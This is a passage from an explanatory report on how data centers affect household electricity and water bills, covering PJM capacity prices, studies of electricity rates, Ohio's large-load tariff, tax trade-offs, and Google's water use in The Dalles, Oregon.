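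The share has fallen mainly because PJM and the region's governors agreed to cap the price, which hides part of the data centers' effect. The monitor estimates in Utility Dive that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions. PJM's simulation suggests it saved another $13.3 billion in the third. The cap also applies to the next auction, scheduled for December 2026, but PJM warns that a cap can discourage companies from building power plants.

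Very little extra demand produced these increases. Data centers raised the amount of capacity PJM bought for the year that began in June 2026 by 0.7% and the total cost of that capacity by 82.1%, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

High prices should eventually attract new plants and bring costs back down, but so far they have attracted few. The July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026), and secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades. One study that Lahvis and colleagues cite found that gas projects had taken an average of 7.4 years to go from application to grid connection agreement. PJM has since reformed the process, and developers have applied to connect about 220,000 megawatts, though many of those projects may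 never open.

### How much of the increase to blame on data centers

The monitor's figures are estimates of what would have happened without data centers. With less demand and lower prices, some power plant owners might have closed old plants, which would have pushed the price back up, so the true effect could be smaller than $29.4 billion over the four auctions.

PJM also buys capacity for data centers that don't exist yet. In the auction for the year beginning in June 2027, forecasts of future data centers raised prices by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), which cites the monitor. The association represents factories that buy a lot of power. If the forecasts turn out too high, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

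PJM's forecasts have a mixed record. In the summer of 2025, large new loads used 12% more power than forecast in Dominion's zone and 14% more in the Chicago area. In three other zones, the expected loads didn't appear.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM's rules instead. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure, and estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Data centers may still be partly responsible, because a badly designed auction would make their demand more expensive for everyone. But the estimate suggests that PJM could reduce the cost to customers without turning data centers away.

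PJM's wholesale power costs rose 54% in 2025, from $43.5 billion to $67 billion, Utility Dive reported. Energy, whose price varies with fuel costs and the weather, accounts for more than half of that increase, and capacity for roughly a third. The monitor says data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too, but the $29.4 billion covers only capacity.

### What a New Jersey household pays

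New Jersey's utilities rely on PJM's markets for their customers' power, so a higher price in PJM's capacity auction raises household bills. Capacity in the state's zones cost $53.31 per megawatt-day in the year beginning June 2024 and will cost $333.69 in the year beginning June 2027.

A customer of Public Service Electric & Gas, one of the state's utilities, might need about 2.5 kilowatts of capacity to run a home with air conditioning on the hottest days. That capacity cost about $49 a year at the old price and will cost about $304 at the new one. If data centers account for 40% of the cost, as the monitor's figures imply, they add about $120 a year to the bill, or $10 a month. A small apartment would pay less and a large house more. (This assumes that the supplier passes on the auction price in full.)

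Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Other customers had smaller increases. When the price rose again for the year beginning in June 2026, PJM (2025) expected it to add 1.5% to 5% to some bills, depending on how states and suppliers passed it on.

New Jersey households get none of the tax revenue from Virginia's data centers. The newest auction set the same price across PJM's region, so data centers in Loudoun County raise the price of capacity in Newark and Chicago. Dominion's customers in Virginia may be less affected by the auction price, because the utility owns many of the plants that supply them. PJM notes that customers whose suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the full price.

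### The national study that found lower rates

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) finds that data centers modestly lowered residential electricity rates nationwide between 2015 and 2024. The study comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. In Virginia, data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity, but residential rates rose by about the national average.

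Companies look for places with cheap power, so Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 as an instrumental variable. Fiber-optic cables often follow highways and attract data centers, but a 1947 plan shouldn't otherwise affect today's electricity prices once population and economic output are taken into account.

They estimate that data center growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average customer's rate by 6%, based on the effect they found over the whole decade. The effect they found for 2019 to 2024 alone implies a cut of just under 3%. When they compared each state with itself over time, without using the highway plan, the effect was about a tenth of the main estimate.

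The highway plan never changes, so it can only be used to compare one state with another. Spread-out states with many miles of highway may have cheaper power for other reasons, such as good sites for wind farms. The study is good evidence that data centers didn't raise residential rates in most of the country during those years, but weaker evidence that they lowered them.

### Two studies that found higher prices

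Yue and Zeng, whose county comparisons showed job gains mainly in cities, found that electricity prices rose about 5% after a data center opened. This result covers only the areas where they could measure the effect cleanly, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, so it may not apply to the average host county. A 5% increase on a $150 monthly power bill adds $90 a year.

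In the May version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues found higher prices in every period they examined, starting with 1995 to 2005. By 2020, a county whose data center revenue had grown to about 2.7 times its earlier level had an extra price increase of 0.009. The paper labels this a percentage change, or 0.9%, but it is probably 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average county's price in the same data rose by 0.038 over the 25 years, while the national average rose by more than half, from about 6.9 cents to 10.6 cents, so the 0.038 looks like 3.8 cents rather than 3.8%. If so, the estimated effect is closer to 9% of the 2020 price.

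That larger effect is hard to believe, because it disappears when Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state. The main result may therefore reflect expensive power in states such as California, which have many data centers but also pay for wildfire damage and prevention. However, comparing counties within a state can miss a real effect, because a utility usually charges the same rates across many counties. If a data center raises those rates, they rise in neighboring counties as well as the host county.

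### How the findings fit together

Watten and colleagues studied residential customers at the state level, while Alvarez and colleagues studied the average price that all customers in a county pay. A data center can change that average by buying a lot of power at an industrial rate, even if no household's rate changes. The studies therefore contradict each other less than they seem to, but this difference doesn't explain Yue and Zeng's 5% figure.

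The dates of Watten and colleagues' study matter more for today's bills, because its rate data end in 2024 and PJM's higher capacity price took effect in June 2025. For most of the period they studied, the grid had room for new customers. They say that data centers lower the average price only if supplying the extra power costs less than the current average, and warn that shortages could reverse their result. Gas turbines and transformers are already scarce. Utilities might also build plants for data centers that never arrive, leaving other customers to pay for the plants.

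PJM is now in that kind of shortage, so the monitor's estimates are a better guide to bills there than the national average. Rates could still fall, as Trump predicted in July, in a region that has spare power or can build quickly.

### Whether data centers pay for their own power

Trump said in July that data centers must pay for their own power, and the administration relies on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to make them do so. Seven major technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the pledge at the White House on March 4, 2026, promising to protect consumers from the cost of powering their data centers. According to *WATCH LIVE* (Rowe, 2026), Trump was expected to announce on July 23 that 23 governors had also signed.

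The pledge is voluntary, so a household that pays too much can't use it to get its money back. Enforcement depends on utility regulators, who can write similar terms into binding rates and contracts. The governors' support could help, because states control retail electricity rates.

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, says companies can't keep the promise under PJM's current rules. A data center that buys capacity through the ordinary auction pays the same price as everyone else, but its purchase raises that price, so paying its own bill in full doesn't cover the extra cost to other customers.

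Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. The ordinary auction would then cover other customers and data centers that were operating by June 1, 2026. Monitoring Analytics argues that this design would be consistent with the pledge.

PJM has chosen a more limited plan, a special "backstop" purchase to cover its shortfall. It filed the plan with federal regulators this summer and said the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure* reports that an earlier political statement called for charging the costs first to utilities with data centers. Each state would still have to make sure that those utilities charged the data centers rather than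 their other customers.

### Ohio's large-load tariff

Ohio went further than a pledge in July 2025, when its utility regulator approved a large-load tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, where many companies want to build data centers. New data centers that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need each month, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up to full use. Companies must also show that they can afford the commitment and must pay a fee if they leave early.

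Under these terms, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses only 40 still pays for 85. Other customers are therefore less likely to have to pay for lines the utility built for that company.

The tariff greatly reduced demand forecasts before it had much effect on bills. Companies had requested more than 30,000 megawatts from AEP Ohio, but the total fell to about 13,000 once they faced the new terms. Many of the requests were evidently speculative. Removing them could save money across PJM, because forecast demand from unbuilt data centers accounts for so much of the capacity price.

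But AEP Ohio's tariff mainly protects customers from the cost of lines and substations. A data center that meets all the tariff's terms still adds to demand in PJM's auction. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have also pursued minimum bills or long-term contracts for large customers, according to Watten and colleagues.

### What JLARC found in Virginia

JLARC's 2024 study also found that other customers weren't subsidizing Virginia's data centers. The rates at the time assigned costs fairly to the customers who caused them, including data centers. This supports the industry's view that data centers have been covering their own costs.

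JLARC still expected bills to rise because utilities will need to build more plants and lines to meet the growth in demand, and the usual method of dividing costs will charge households for part of the expense. It estimated that this could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion customer's bill by 2040. Changes in how Virginia divides the costs could reduce that increase.

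### Tax savings and power costs for one household

These estimates can be compared with the tax savings in the hypothetical town from the start, where the owner of a $300,000 home paid $3,000 in property tax. If the town uses all the new revenue to cut taxes, a fully taxed $2 billion data center saves that owner $857 a year, and one with an 85% abatement saves $170. The table assumes a power bill of $1,800 a year before any change, and 2.5 kilowatts of capacity for the PJM case.

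| Change in yearly power bill | Data center taxed in full | 85% abatement | Nearby town with no data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls $49 (Watten and colleagues, 2019 to 2024) | $906 ahead | $219 ahead | $49 ahead |
| Rises $90 (Yue and Zeng) | $767 ahead | $80 ahead | $90 behind |
| Rises $120 (PJM capacity, year beginning June 2027) | $737 ahead | $50 ahead | $120 behind |
| Rises $444 (JLARC's highest estimate for 2040) | $413 ahead | $274 behind | $444 behind |

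In a small town that taxes its data center in full, a homeowner's tax saving is larger than the increase in their electricity bill in every case. With the abatement, a bill increase of more than $170 a year would exceed the saving, and JLARC's lowest estimate is almost exactly that much.

The saving shrinks quickly in larger counties. To offset $120 of added power cost, the homeowner needs a 4% cut in a $3,000 tax bill. A fully taxed $2 billion data center can provide that cut only if the county has no more than $48 billion of other property. With the 85% abatement, the limit falls to about $7 billion.

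Loudoun's homeowners almost certainly come out ahead. The $120 is measured against a region with no data centers, and on the same basis, even the lowest estimate has Loudoun's data centers saving a homeowner $1,500 a year in taxes. The average tax bill fell by only $57 in 2025, but that is a one-year change, so it isn't comparable to the $120.

A town also can't avoid most of the power cost by refusing a data center. The $120 comes from data centers across PJM's region, so one project would barely change it. If the company builds elsewhere on the same grid instead, the town's residents pay nearly the same power bill and lose the tax revenue. A town that can tax a data center in full therefore has a good financial reason to accept it, even if the region would be better off with fewer.

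For the region, the power costs look larger than the tax gains. Loudoun and Prince William expect about $1.85 billion in taxes from data centers in the fiscal year that began in July 2026. Data centers' share of PJM's capacity bill for almost the same 12 months is $7.3 billion, about four times as much. The actual gap is smaller because data centers pay some of the $7.3 billion themselves, some utilities avoid the auction price, and other counties also collect data center taxes. But most households that share the rest of the bill live in places that collect little or no tax from data centers.

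## The Dalles, Oregon, and Newton County, Georgia: water use and water bills

A data center can raise its neighbors' water bills as well as their power bills. Google uses nearly 40% of the water in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,200 people. City planners expect a typical household's water bill to almost triple by 2044. Google has paid for wells, tanks and pumps to serve its newest buildings. The city also needs to replace its very old water system, so data centers can account for only part of the increase.

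### How a data center uses water

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In an evaporative cooling system, water carries that heat outside, where some of the water evaporates and removes it. The remaining water recirculates, but operators have to drain some periodically to keep the rest clean, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026). Operators have to replace both losses with fresh water.

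Google took 355 million gallons of water from the city of The Dalles in 2021. Google (2023) reports that it "consumed", or used up, almost 275 million gallons of that. The other 80 million gallons presumably went down the sewer.

A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and needs much less new water, but it still has to release the heat somewhere. If it uses fans and outdoor air, it needs almost no water and more electricity. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, point out that this extra demand for power comes at the summer peak, when the grid is already under strain. (If the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower, the building can still use a lot of water, so the label "closed-loop" doesn't settle the question.)

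Gavin Baker's proposal to require closed-loop cooling could therefore move some of the cost from water bills to power bills. If dry cooling added 10 megawatts to the demand of a data center on the mid-Atlantic grid on the hottest days, it would cost about $1.2 million a year at the capacity price for the year beginning in June 2027. The added demand would also raise the price for everyone else. Google says cooling with water keeps the energy overhead at its second campus in The Dalles to 6%, compared with an industry average of 57%, though some of that gap must come from better equipment and design.

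Harvard researchers estimated that 472 large US data centers account for about 300 billion liters of water a year, roughly three quarters of it used to generate their electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). The remaining quarter, used on site, averages about 115,000 gallons a day per data center. On-site use ranges from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million, according to the Pacific Institute (2026). On-site use is what matters for the host town's water bills, because the power plants may be far away.

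### Why the hottest days matter most

A data center's yearly water use can make it look easier to supply than it is. If a data center averages 1 million gallons a day but needs 3 million in a heat wave, the town needs pipes, pumps and a treatment plant that can deliver 3 million. Han and colleagues argue that this peak capacity is becoming a bottleneck because many American communities don't have enough to spare.

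As with electricity, a data center can lower everyone's water rates where the system has spare capacity. A town that has to build a new treatment plant may need to raise rates unless the company covers the cost.

### Google's share of the city's water

Google opened its first data center in The Dalles in 2006. The figures below for 2012, 2023 and 2024 come from city records reported by Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) in Ehrlich (2026), *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, and its follow-up, Ehrlich (2026), *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*. The 2021 figure comes from WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, and the 2025 figure from OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026).

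| Year | Google's water use | Average per day | Share of city use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 million gallons | 0.28 million | 12% |
| 2021 | 355 million gallons | 0.97 million | 29% |
| 2023 | 383.9 million gallons | 1.05 million | not given |
| 2024 | 434.4 million gallons | 1.19 million | about a third |
| 2025 | nearly 550 million gallons | 1.5 million | nearly 40% |

Google's water use has more than quintupled since 2012, while the city's population has grown by 12%. Google accounted for roughly three quarters of the growth in the city's total use between 2012 and 2024, based on its share in each year.

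Residents couldn't see any of this when the city negotiated its main water deal with Google in 2021. Wasco County's district attorney ruled that Google's water use was a public record, and the city sued The Oregonian/OregonLive to overturn the ruling, according to SEJ's *The Dalles Sues To Keep Google’s Water Use A Secret*. Google considered the figures a trade secret and paid the city's legal fees. After 13 months, and long after the council had approved the deal, the city settled, released ten years of data and agreed to honor future requests.

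### What Google paid for

Under that deal, Google spent about $28.5 million on water and sewer works for two new data centers on the site of a former aluminum smelter. The city now owns two new wells, storage tanks and pump stations. In the wet season it can pump surplus treated water into the aquifer, then recover it in summer to help meet peak demand. Google also gave the city groundwater rights to more than 100 million gallons a year (Google, 2026). In return, the city guaranteed the company a set amount of water.

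Google says the 100 million gallons is more than its new buildings will need. The contribution is real but modest compared with the growth in the company's water use, which rose by about 115 million gallons in 2025 alone.

Columbia Community Connection's *TD Council passes $111 million budget with little push back* reported that city councilor Timothy McGlothlin called the project "a big one", built at Google's expense, and added that "we get to sell the water back to them". For the new buildings' water supply, this arrangement comes close to Trump's July demand that companies pay for their own water and leave any surplus to the community.

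### What the tax agreements excuse

Google also pays far less property tax than it would without the four tax agreements its subsidiary Design LLC has made with the city and Wasco County. The City of The Dalles' *Adopted Budget Book 2025-26* describes these agreements.

| Agreement | Paid up front | Paid each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 (finished) | $280,000 | $250,000 |
| 2013 | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
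| 2015–16 | about $2.8 million, in stages | $1.2 million to $1.8 million in the first three years |
| 2021, for the smelter site | not given | some property tax, a community service fee and a guaranteed payment |

Together, the agreements cut Google's property tax by 92%, Ehrlich reported, and the company paid $7.3 million in 2025, including the community service fee. If the 92% includes the fee, the full bill would have been about $91 million, and the agreements excused about $84 million of it. The $28.5 million Google spent on the water system would then equal about four months of excused tax. If the 92% excludes the fee, the excused amount is smaller. Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026) gives a higher 2025 figure, $9.8 million in taxes and fees from the newest campus alone, probably because it counts payments that the $7.3 million excludes.

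City officials dispute that Google paid for the water works in exchange for tax breaks. Dave Anderson, the city's retired public works director, objected when OPB described it that way, and the $28.5 million appears only in the water agreement. But Google signed the 2021 tax agreement the day after the council approved the water agreement, and Mayor Richard Mays told the council that the two "were closely related". As in Abilene, whether the city got a good deal depends on whether Google would have built there without the tax break.

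The Dalles has mostly used Google's payments for services and construction, including a fire station and a community college skills center. The city's property tax rate is permanently set at about 30 cents per $100, so the payments add to its budget without lowering the rate.

### Why residents' water rates are rising

A household that uses 8,000 gallons a month paid $55.30 before the city began raising its rates. City planners expect the same household to pay $80.82 by 2030 and $151.70 by 2044. The first increase was 7.3%, after nearly ten years without one. General inflation of 2.5% a year would bring the bill to about $91 over 20 years, which would account for less than half of the projected increase.

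The money will pay for a water system plan that costs about $259 million over 20 years. The two largest items, which make up 57% of the total, are $88 million to replace and expand a 75-year-old treatment plant and nearly $59 million to replace 80-year-old pipes. The city lost 17.5% of its water in 2024, and cutting that to the state's 10% target would save about as much water a year as the increase in Google's annual use in 2025. City officials say much of this work would be necessary even if nobody built another data center, which is surely true given the age of the equipment.

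But they also expect most of the growth in demand to come from businesses, with commercial and industrial use rising from about 2.6 million gallons a day in 2024 to 5.7 million in 2044 while household use barely changes. The treatment plant has to be expanded as well as replaced, and the plan includes a $19.7 million storage tank near Google's new data centers. Some of the growth may come from other companies. The forecast includes an unnamed industrial customer that would need about 1 million gallons a day, and Anderson says it is not Google. Google hasn't yet reached the maximum in its own agreement, according to WaterWatch's *The Dalles, Conservation Groups Spar Over Reservoir Expansion*.

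Nobody has separated the cost of replacing the old system from the cost of serving new industry, so the share of the rate increase that data centers cause is unknown. Payments under the 2021 tax agreement should contribute about $3 million a year to the water system. If they last the full 20 years, they would cover nearly a quarter of the plan's cost. Loans and water customers will cover the rest. The city says the first two years of rate increases would have been substantially higher without Google's money.

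Columbia Community Connection reports that Google would pay the city more than $1 million a year for 1.4 billion gallons, or roughly 71 cents per 1,000 gallons. The household with the $55.30 bill paid $6.91 per 1,000 gallons. Some of that gap is normal, because it costs more to serve thousands of small customers through small pipes. Adding the $3 million a year brings Google's price to about $6.20 per 1,000 gallons at its 2025 level of use, nearly what the household paid. At 1.4 billion gallons, that price would drop to about $2.90 unless the payments also grew. Google's contribution looks fair now, but may not if its use keeps rising this quickly.

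### The reservoir and the dry summer of 2026

The city also wants to enlarge the reservoir that stores much of its water. A bill in Congress would give the city about 150 acres of national forest around the dam. Ehrlich reported that the expansion would more than triple the reservoir's capacity. Environmental groups suspect that the water is for Google and worry about threatened fish in the Dog River, which feeds the reservoir.

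Officials point out that they have planned an expansion since 1991, 15 years before Google's first data center opened. McGlothlin said that environmental change and long-term demand were driving the effort and that it was not directly tied to Google, according to the City of The Dalles' *Minutes, City Council Meeting, January 26, 2026* (2026). But in 2020 the city told the US Forest Service that the reservoir would be big enough for at least another ten years, and a year later Google announced its two new buildings. Google's growth makes the expansion more useful, but that doesn't prove the city planned it for Google.

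The city's water supply became tight in 2026 after a record low snowpack and a wildfire. From September 8, the city asked customers to voluntarily water their lawns less and take shorter showers, but it exempted commercial and industrial operations, according to Hoyenga (2026), in *Voluntary Water Restrictions Start September 8, 2026*. The exemption covered the city's largest customer. The city expected savings on lawns and in homes to be enough.

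### Newton County and the complaints about wells

Meta's Stanton Springs data center is in Newton County, Georgia, where some residents have complained about problems with their wells. The complaints alone don't show that the data center caused the problems. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centers in Georgia typically buy water from a city or county utility. Using that water for cooling wouldn't dry up a neighbor's well unless the utility drew on the same groundwater.

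Construction is a more plausible cause, because digging and blasting can stir up sediment or change how groundwater flows. Drought or a worn-out pump can produce similar symptoms. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need measurements taken from the wells before construction began, and measurements from similar wells farther away.

Rogers and colleagues, whose report draws on a workshop of Georgia experts, warn that data centers could also raise residents' water bills. Utilities usually plan for gradual population growth, but a data center can add a large demand all at once. The utility then has to build sooner than it expected, and residents may pay for it through higher rates. The report doesn't measure how much anyone's bill has risen. Whether Meta has paid for its own supply depends on its contract with the local utility, the cost of any expansion it made necessary, and how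 the utility divided that cost among its customers. Without those details, Newton County isn't evidence for or against Trump's promise.

### Water use in other counties

Like The Dalles, other places use more water after data centers arrive. In the revised version of their national study, Alvarez and colleagues find a sustained increase in the water that public systems withdraw. They also find more jobs and businesses, so some of the extra water may go to those businesses and their workers instead of to cooling. Higher withdrawals also don't show that household bills went up.

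A data center's effect on a water system depends greatly on the size of the system. Data centers in Hillsboro, a much larger Oregon city near Portland, used about 111 million gallons in 2025, slightly more than Google used in The Dalles in 2012. Google's use was 12% of the water in The Dalles, while the data centers' use was only 1.76% of the water in Hillsboro, according to the City of Hillsboro (2026).
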